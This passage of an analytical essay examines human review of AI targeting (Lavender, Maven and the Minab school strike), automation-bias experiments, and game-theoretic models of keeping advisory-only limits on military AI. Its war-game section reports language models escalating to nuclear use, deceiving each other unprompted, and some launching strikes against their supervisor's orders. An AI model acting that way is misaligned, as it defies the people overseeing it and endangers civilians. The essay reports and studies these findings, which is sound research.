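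Refusing may also be harder than approving. An officer who approves a bad target can point to the recommendation, while one who refuses to strike a real launcher may have to explain the next rocket attack. If the form requires a written reason only for refusals, a tired officer has one more motive to approve. Some psychological evidence suggests otherwise, since people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, as Kahn and colleagues point out. But once a program has recommended a strike, approval is the default, and refusal may look like the action that needs justifying.

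Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, blame the arrangements for human approval more than the technology. They argue that American and Israeli operators can formally veto every target, but that incentives, political pressure and opaque software make real control unlikely. Language models make control harder still because they present wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

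Staff who only check a program's proposed targets get little practice at finding targets themselves. After a few years, the command may have no one whose own judgment is good enough to check the program's.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds per picture. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer.

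The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. These eight combinations, plus rounds without advice, made up the nine conditions.

People changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. The human analyst persuaded more people than the AI when both were well tested, but the AI persuaded more when both were still in testing. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice also varied with how much people knew about AI and had used it, from 20% for those with the least background to 25% in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The last figure is the least certain because few people were near the top of the scale. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

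People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often after AI advice, more than 25% of the time compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. This suggests that officers who lose the skill to judge a target unaided will defer to the software more often.

The advice was often right, so switching was not in itself a mistake. The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring automation bias. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared these cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had some university education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the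 paper's statistical model estimates the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

Cadets were better at the task, with 77% of practice rounds correct against 52%, but the gap in automation bias remained after adjusting for this in the model. They also switched almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, while that description made little difference to the younger public sample. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

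Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, and 45% would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice they received. The paper counts anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, so the figure probably includes many people whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's.

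Neither experiment closely resembles a targeting cell. Participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice, whereas targeting staff often see the program's proposal first. The design also could not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software raised no alert. And the AI was wrong half the time, which should have made participants suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently very accurate. The true rate in a command post could therefore be well above 8%. It could also be lower, because officers have more than ten seconds of evidence to go on and far more at stake than bonus points on a course.

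### The arithmetic of weak review

If a program makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 10% of them are wrong, reviewers who catch one error in five stop 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations and approve the other 80. In general, the number of wrong approvals is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

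If the reviewers refuse nothing else, 980 strikes go ahead and about 8.2% of them hit the wrong target. Human review therefore lowers the error rate by less than two percentage points. To cut wrong approvals to ten a day, reviewers would have to catch nine errors in ten.

Better software reduces the harm, but it may also weaken the review. Suppose engineers halve the program's error rate to 5%, and the reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, catch only one in ten. They then approve 45 wrong targets a day, down from 80. But they stop only five errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a commander short of staff could reasonably ask whether they are still needed.

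### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that reviewers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. At that pace one officer could review 1,000 names in under six hours. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

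Outside researchers largely agree that Israel used Lavender, and a second program called Gospel, to help generate targets, but they disagree about how people reviewed the results. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

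When a targeting program gives each person a score, the most important human decision may be where to set the threshold for counting someone as a "militant". Lowering it can add thousands of names in an afternoon. The officer who later reviews one name doesn't see that choice or its effect on the error rate. The commander who sets the threshold makes a real decision, but it covers a whole class of people, so it cannot replace the separate decision on each target that an advisory-only limit requires.

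Küsters and Conradie cite the Utrecht law scholar Jessica Dorsey, who says only about 90% of the targets identified were legitimate military ones. That would match the 10% error rate in the example above. But her figure probably comes from the same anonymous officers as the 20-second figure, so neither confirms the other. The 20-second reviews remain a serious allegation from people who said they took part, but the allegation may be true only of some reviewers in some weeks of the war rather than of a standing practice.

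### Maven and the school in Minab

The war between the United States and Iran is a better-documented case, though much about it is still secret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, but its regional commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026).

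The missiles hit the building they were aimed at. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the UN mission rejected the possibility that the school was struck by accident during an attack on a neighbouring military facility. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and its investigators said that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The error therefore lay in identifying the building. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military's intelligence record was out of date.

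AI's role is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the fullest account, by Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and that Maven listed it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

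Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October or announced when it would.

Küsters and Conradie go further, writing in April that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, an Anthropic language model integrated into Maven, had identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack essay and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was wrongly blamed. This support is thin, and EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's later account mentions Maven but no language model, so the claim about Claude remains an allegation for now.

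If Bloomberg's sources are right, more time alone might not have saved the school. An officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the official database would have found that they matched, because Maven had relied on the same outdated record. The check would have seemed independent but added no information. A recent satellite image of the playground might have exposed the error. Staff using the same database without any AI could have made the same mistake, so the software was probably not the root cause. But it let staff process many more targets, too quickly for anyone to look at what was actually there, and the people whose job was to look were missing.

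Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, The Yeshiva World reports. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more open-source information and update planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders make the decisions.

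These changes should catch more errors of the kind that led to Minab. They also leave the software to do part of its own checking, so staff may come to treat a building without a warning flag as cleared. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, and a school that appears in no source will not trigger a flag.

### Language models in war games

Beyond single targets, leaders may ask software whether to escalate or even go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect AI to contribute more directly to such decisions soon. They worry mainly that language models sound as if they had weighed the matter, which may tempt leaders to defer to them and feel less responsible for the result.

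In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. The models could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In 2025 Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models and found that those with better reasoning were not reliably safer. Some models took catastrophic actions without being asked, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

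In the newest of these experiments, published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 nuclear crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Küsters and Conradie report that the models deceived each other without being told to and reasoned at length about what their opponent believed. None of them accommodated the other side or withdrew, even under acute pressure, and some games reached strategic nuclear attack. High credibility on both sides made escalation faster, although deterrence theory holds that two sides who believe each other's threats will be more careful.

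Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. A more basic limit is that the models played the leaders themselves rather than advising a person, so the games show what a model might recommend but not how often a real commander would accept it. A commander has advisers who disagree with each other, knows people who would die, and can telephone an ally or wait a day. The designers of a game also decide which actions are available and when it ends, and a model may choose differently when it recognises that it is in a game.

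Researchers could help assess an advisory-only limit by giving serving officers a simulated crisis and an AI adviser, making the adviser too aggressive for half of them, and comparing the two groups' orders. The officers would not face real danger, but the test would measure how much the advice influenced their orders.

### When AI advice prevents mistakes

Rejecting a system's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If so, the crew would have held fire had they deferred to the system.

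The aircraft experiment also gives some evidence that AI advice can help people with poor judgment if they know when to distrust it. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly when practicing the task and then changed an answer after AI advice. Only about half of the changes were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

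Evidence from actual wars is much weaker. Project Maven's algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) finds that civilian harm increased after their introduction, and finds no evidence that they reduced it. But the number of strikes that used them is classified, so nobody outside the military can say whether the algorithms caused any of the increase. More strikes or looser rules could also have caused it. Küsters and Conradie find no evidence so far that AI targeting has reduced civilian casualties, but say it might under different controls.

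Both sides of this argument can be right if one counts errors per strike and the other counts total deaths. Suppose a staff without AI attacks 100 targets a day and gets 15 of them wrong. With the program in the earlier example, it attacks 980 and gets 80 wrong. The error rate falls from 15% to about 8%, but more than five times as many strikes hit the wrong target.

The case for AI is strongest where the software can only remove targets from a list. A program that compares each approved target with recent images and warns of a school or a clinic cannot directly add a victim, and a false warning causes a delay. The program can still cause harm if staff rely on its warnings and check less carefully themselves.

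### Measuring whether review is real

A signature proves little, so a military that wants to know whether its officers really decide has to measure their work. The simplest measure is the time an officer spends on each case, but the average can mislead. If an officer spends 15 minutes on each of ten difficult targets and 20 seconds on each of 90 others, the average is 108 seconds, although nine targets in ten got almost no attention. The full distribution is more useful, but it overstates attention if officers leave files open while they do something else. A short review can also be adequate if analysts have already spent days on the file and the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed.

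A second measure is the refusal rate. If officers refuse nothing in thousands of cases, they are probably not reviewing much. But a refusal rate of 2% could mean that the software is wrong 2% of the time and the officers catch every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in five, as in the example above. Setting a target for refusals would make the rate even less informative, since officers could meet the target by refusing a few proposals at random.

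Planted errors come closer to measuring whether officers are really checking recommendations. Supervisors add recommendations they know are wrong to the queue and count how many the officers catch. The test must run on a separate channel or have a reliable block later in the process, so that an error the officers miss never leads to a strike.

The result is only as good as the planted errors. If officers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%. Officers may learn to recognise the tests or hear when one is due. Testers also tend to plant the mistakes they can think of, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof. A test team that trusted the official database would not have planted the error that led to Minab, because that error was in the database.

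A command could reduce some of these problems by following the same order as the aircraft experiment. For a random sample of cases, an officer would record a judgment from the raw evidence before seeing the program's recommendation. If officers agree with the program far more often when they see its recommendation first, they are deferring to it. These checks would also keep officers in practice at judging targets for themselves. But they take extra time from people who have little to spare, and outsiders would need some way to trust the logs.

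## When keeping the limit pays and when cheating pays

A government can use planted errors and blind samples to test whether its own officers really decide, but it can't test a rival's officers this way. A state that accepts slower approval and staffs it properly therefore has to consider what it would lose if its rival has secretly stopped doing the same, and what it could gain by stopping first.

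### A game with four outcomes

Game theorists model this problem as two states that each choose between keeping the limit and letting weapons act on their own. T (temptation) is a state's payoff if only it breaks the limit, and S ("sucker") is its payoff if only it keeps the limit. R (reward) is each state's payoff if both keep it, and P (punishment) is each state's payoff if neither does. The numbers below are invented.

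| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival goes autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps the limit** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **State goes autonomous** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

With this ordering, T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by going autonomous whether its rival is restrained (5 rather than 3) or autonomous (1 rather than 0). Both states therefore go autonomous and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stayed restrained.

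If R and T are swapped, so that R is 5 and T is 3, the result is an assurance game. A state loses 2 points by cheating on a restrained rival, so its only reason to go autonomous is fear that the rival will. If the rival will keep the limit with probability p, the state expects 5p from keeping it too and 3p + (1 − p) from dropping it. Keeping the limit is worthwhile if p is at least one third. If facing autonomous weapons without having any would mean losing a war, S might be −5, and p would have to be at least three quarters.

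Anything that makes a rival's restraint more believable helps directly in an assurance game. It achieves little by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state would gain by cheating even if it fully trusted its rival to keep the limit.

Two states probably face different games in different missions. For strikes on fixed targets, going autonomous saves minutes but removes a check that catches errors, so T may well be below R. For hunting mobile launchers under jamming, T is probably well above R. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors fielded "Terminators" that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. If speed matters more than the quality of decisions, S is far below P and no state can risk being the only one that keeps the limit.

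### Accidental escalation

Autonomous forces can also start fights that neither government wants. Suppose one navy programs its drones to close in on any vessel that blocks their path, and another programs its drones to fire on anything that closes in quickly. Each rule looks reasonable to the staff who wrote it. If the two groups meet near a disputed reef, shooting could start within seconds.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, examines such encounters. Human crews can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard it when it no longer fits. Autonomous systems follow their programming, so a government that sends them into a crisis commits itself in advance to how they will respond. Drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in places including the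 South China Sea and the Strait of Hormuz.

CNAS wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. That part of the argument is out of date, because today's language models can. But the problem of how opposing systems interact remains, because neither side can test its system against the other's real one before the two meet.

Paul Scharre, a vice president at CNAS who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares the danger to "flash crashes" in stock markets. Trading programs that react in milliseconds have contributed to these sudden plunges in prices, and exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre warned of a "flash war" that would have no circuit breaker, though he expects warfare at that speed to be decades away.

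Whether these accidents turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game depends on how likely they are when only one side is autonomous. Suppose an accidental war would take 40 points from each side, and its probability is 2% if one side is autonomous and 6% if both are. Then T falls from 5 to 4.2, S from 0 to −0.8 and P from 1 to −1.4. Each side still does better by cheating on a restrained rival, because 4.2 is more than the 3 points it gets from mutual restraint (R). T would fall below R only if the risk with one autonomous side exceeded 5%.

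Clashes between two autonomous forces mainly lower P, and in this example they push it below S. This creates a game of chicken, in which a state would rather stay restrained than automate after its rival has. The first state to automate can then expect the other to hold back, which gives both an incentive to move early. The strongest support for restraint would therefore come from evidence that autonomous weapons endanger their owner even when nobody else has them.

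### How quickly a rival must find cheating

Rivals face each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats today may be worse off later. Let each period be a month and δ be the weight a government puts on next month compared with this one. At δ = 0.95, 100 points next month are worth 95 now. Suppose each state keeps the limit until it finds the other cheating, then permanently switches to autonomous AI.

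A state that always complies gets R every month, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A state that cheats and is found out after k months gets T for those k months and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P] / (1 − δ).

Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), and rearranging gives

**δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

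The right side is the gain from cheating divided by what the cheater loses when the rival responds. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.95^13 is 0.513 and 0.95^14 is 0.488, the rival must detect the cheating and respond within 13 months, because k strictly includes the time for both.

| Change to the example | Longest delay that still deters |
|---|---|
| None | 13 months |
| More patient government (δ = 0.99) | 68 months |
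| Less patient government (δ = 0.90) | 6 months |
| More tempting breakout (T = 9) | 5 months |
| Worse outcome if both go autonomous (P = 0.5) | 15 months |

The last row shows that accidents between autonomous forces can help sustain the limit in repeated play, because they make retaliation more frightening. But this works only while P stays above S. If P falls below S, a government that discovered cheating would do better to tolerate it than to retaliate, and its rival could work this out in advance.

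War and crisis make the limit harder to keep because victory becomes more valuable and the distant future matters less. With T = 9 and δ = 0.8, the longest delay is one month. An agreement that looks secure in peacetime may therefore fail in the first weeks of a war.

Permanent retaliation also works poorly for a limit meant to last indefinitely. If there is a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the limit has a 70% chance of collapsing by mistake within ten years. Retaliating for one year and then returning to restraint would avoid that, but it shortens the longest delay from 13 months to 7.

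Having no end date helps in one respect. If both states knew that the limit would expire in December, neither would have a reason to comply in December, so the threat of a December response could not deter cheating in November. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so neither state would have a reason to comply at any point.

Even when the condition holds, restraint can last but is not guaranteed. If each state expects the other to use autonomous AI, it is also stable for both to use it.

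### Quick victory

The derivation assumes that a month always comes when the cheater pays. A cheater that wins outright before the rival responds never reaches that month. Let q be the probability of such a victory, and suppose the winner keeps getting T forever. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − q)(T − P)].

In the original example, a 25% chance of victory cuts the longest delay from 13 months to 7, and a 40% chance cuts it to 3. At 50%, the right-hand side equals 1, and no delay is short enough to preserve the limit. More patience does not help at that point, because a more patient government also values a permanent victory more.

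This is why the response window matters more than the delay alone. The window is the time a rival has to detect a breakout (a secret or sudden move to forbidden use) and respond before the advantage becomes decisive.

The war in Ukraine offers little evidence that autonomous weapons would bring a quick victory on land. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to be making the front lines more static, since neither side can gather forces for an assault without being seen. A short war over an island is more worrying. If autonomous drones could find and destroy most of a rival's mobile missile launchers in two days, that might decide the campaign before an inquiry could establish who had approved the strikes.

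### How fast a breakout could be

A state that abandons an advisory-only limit may already own everything it needs, whereas a state that builds a secret nuclear weapon has to produce the material and assemble the device. The first state's sensors find the targets, its software ranks them and assigns drones to them, and its drones can finish an attack without a pilot. Only an officer's approval is still required, and engineers could remove that requirement with a software update or a change of setting. Warship crews can already remove it by switching their air defences to automatic mode.

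*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) lists speed of conversion among the features that decide whether states can tell permitted from forbidden technology. The paper is about civilian equipment, but its reasoning also applies to military AI. Outsiders have time to notice a slow conversion, but they have almost no time if changing a setting is enough to let an advisory system act on its own.

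An officer who catches an AI's mistakes is part of the system, and without the officer those mistakes would lead to strikes. A careful military should therefore take the time to test the AI before letting it act without the officer. But militaries do skip tests when they are in a hurry. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

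Engineers can also do much of the testing within the limit. An advisory system that makes 1,000 recommendations a day produces about 30,000 comparisons a month between what the software proposed and what officers decided. Engineers can use that record to estimate how the weapon would behave on its own. The record is less useful for predicting how the enemy would adapt or what would happen when thousands of drones act at once.

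The time needed for doctrine and training is harder to shorten. In Scharre's view, working out how to use a technology usually matters more than having it first, and armies often learn how to use it only by fighting. Commanders would need to know where their own troops can move safely while drones are choosing targets, and pilots would need to know how to share the sky with the drones. A warship's crew could break the limit in seconds by switching on an automatic mode, but an army that wanted to fight a whole campaign this way would probably need months of exercises, which a rival might notice. Scharre says navies have had automatic modes for decades and have not used them widely in conflict, which suggests that having such a mode does not create much temptation to use it.

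### Gan's model of an AI pause

The most detailed recent analysis of a response window is about AI research rather than weapons. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development while each worries that the other will continue in secret.

The follower starts six months behind the leader. At first it makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, but it has fewer left to absorb as it catches up. If it cheats at the start of the pause, it therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme launched later moves faster, although the gap between the two countries looks the same. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

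Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the letters used above, the example sets T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, so they catch it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater that they catch in time gets P, and one that they miss gets T. Cheating stops paying when

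m × w ≥ ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383.

That corresponds to a 32% chance of being caught. A country that cheated would go undetected about two times in three, but the loss if it were caught would be large enough to make cheating unattractive.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m points, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains from cooperation, so the most monitoring they will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, cooperation requires a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and cooperation can no longer be sustained.

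The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the date becomes month 10.9. Agreement is harder between rivals of similar strength. A follower six months behind but with equal computing power catches up with the leader in 4.4 months, so no agreement can begin at the original monitoring cost.

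Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says that the main ones are not based on evidence, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also leaves out false alarms. Cooperation depends heavily on the threat to respond. When Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe from the scenario behind the model, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat is not credible. Cooperation then becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

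### From a research pause to a limit on use

The central mechanism also applies to weapons. Even if two states keep the limit perfectly, the time they have to respond to a breakout can shrink, because the limit does not stop them from buying drones or improving the software that recommends targets. Each new drone that can finish an attack by itself adds to the force a state could use on the day it drops the limit. A detection standard that is fast enough in the first year may therefore be far too slow by the fifth.

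Gan's dates do not apply to military AI, and neither does the reason the window shrinks. In the model, a cheater needs months of research to catch up. Two armies with similar advisory systems are already even, and Gan finds that between equals a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. The model then needs a threshold for a decisive lead. For weapons, the equivalent threshold is the number of days of autonomous attacks that would decide a war.

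If a breakout takes three days, or about a tenth of a month, and Gan's payoffs stay the same, deterrence would take 3.8 findings a month, about 120 times as much monitoring as at the start of Gan's pause. Each country would pay for only about one-seventieth of that. The payoffs are invented, but the calculation shows why inspectors who visit a few times a year could not protect a limit against a three-day breakout.

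Unlike Gan's paused leader, a restrained state may be able to respond within hours. If it has the same drones as its rival and has tested its own software, it can go autonomous as soon as it sees that its rival has. That makes a quick victory less likely, but it also means both states keep a tested autonomous force ready at all times, so each can cheat as fast as the other can respond.

### When inspection exposes secrets

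Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the risk that inspectors learn too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models that risk with one state that might arm and another that wants to be sure it has not. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe to allow, no agreement is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

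In Coe and Vaynman's starkest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that the regime feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. Without that access, inspectors could not reassure the world that the programmes were over, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

They add that the arms races in their cases, from Iraq to the Cold War, account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, though this figure doesn't measure how much of that arming was caused by this dilemma.

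A hopeful result from their model qualifies the argument about quick victory. If monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. The monitoring state would see any violation immediately and be no worse off than if it had never signed. In the repeated game, this is the case k = 0, where δ^k equals 1 and the condition holds whenever R is greater than P. The result also depends on the tempted state getting concessions in return for its restraint, which a game with fixed payoffs leaves out.

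This result applies poorly to autonomous weapons. A violation may become visible only when the attack begins, and a state that has organised its forces around human approval might then be worse prepared than if it had never accepted the limit. Perfect monitoring would also carry serious risks, because inspectors who could confirm that a person approves each strike might learn which decoys fool the software and how many targets the staff can handle in an hour.

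Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and found that states almost never agreed to limit those that both resemble civilian technology and are used throughout the armed forces and the economy. The resemblance makes cheating hard to detect, and the wide use means that an inspection exposes many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI in general to fall into this "dead zone". They suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities, even though states could then respond only after the damage was done.

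An advisory-only limit is already a rule about behaviour, since it allows the software and restricts what may trigger a strike, so states don't have to count algorithms. But observing behaviour helps less than usual, because a crater looks the same whether or not an officer approved the attack. Political uncertainty may sometimes make such a limit easier to negotiate. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can lead adversaries to agreements they would not otherwise have made.

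### Whether there is an arms race

Many officials assume that rivals are already racing. Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that "speed wins" in military AI and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. If rivals are already racing, there may be no mutual restraint left to protect.

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race. His 2021 article uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals, caused by competition between them. Spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes 20 to 25%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. Scharre later put the share at about 1%, and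 told Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that this was "not even a priority".

The 2027 budget request weakens that argument. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The whole request was $1.5 trillion, 42% larger than the current budget and far above Wallace's threshold.

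But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure is the first to combine all unmanned efforts, so part of the jump comes from a change in accounting. Congress also hasn't granted the money. In October Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

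The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides nearly $1.1 trillion, including $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time spending. If the two budgets cover similar accounts, that is growth of about 4% before inflation, which Wallace would call normal.

However, a military can race without increasing its total budget by shifting money from traditional weapons to autonomous ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the department would consider giving up some traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if the extra money did not come (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). American figures alone also cannot settle the question, because Wallace's test needs at least two states and China's spending on military AI is much harder to measure.

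Scharre's position is more worrying than the phrase "no arms race" suggests. He thinks states face a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. He also warns of an "arms race in speed" that could push people out of decisions even if budgets stay flat. This account describes the pressure on an advisory-only limit better than any spending figure does.

Talk of a race can also make restraint less likely by itself. In the assurance game with S at −5, a state keeps the limit only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. If the Chinese government hears the US defence secretary say that speed wins, it has a reason to lower its estimate of that likelihood, whether or not Congress ever funds the drones.

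## What earlier weapons limits show

For more than a century, governments have had to decide whether to keep or break limits on weapons. Some limits held through a world war, and others lasted a few weeks.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare dozens of attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They explain the results by whether states wanted the limit and could make it work.

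In their account, states want a limit when a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Horror includes cruel wounds, civilian deaths, and the danger that a weapon will upset the balance of power or the social order. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but they are so effective that the states that have them won't give them up. Gas is less useful, and most armies have stopped using it.

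A limit can work when it is clear, when forces can obey it in real fighting, when each state can see whether the others comply, and when few states have to agree. Whether it is legally binding seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept to informal understandings. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of reprisal is what restrains armies in wartime.

One of these conditions stands out in each of the five cases below, though we can't isolate causes in history as cleanly as in an experiment.

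### Submarines: a rule on how to use a valuable weapon

Under the old law of naval war, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and could sink one only after bringing the crew to safety. A surface cruiser could do this, but a submarine had no room for the crew and, by surfacing, lost the stealth it depended on.

Germany at first tried to follow these rules in the First World War, then dropped them. In 1930 the main naval powers restated them for submarines in Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty. In 1936 they extended the article "without limitation of time", as Mallison and Mallison recount in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*. On paper, the article limited how states could use submarines, which they remained free to own.

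Germany copied the rule into the code it gave its submarine commanders, and Hitler ordered the navy to follow it on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. By 17 October, about six weeks later, Germany had ordered attacks on all enemy merchant ships without warning.

Britain had made it very hard for submarines to obey the rule that they warn merchant ships before attacking. British merchant ships carried guns, reported submarines by radio and had orders to ram them if possible, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning risked being destroyed.

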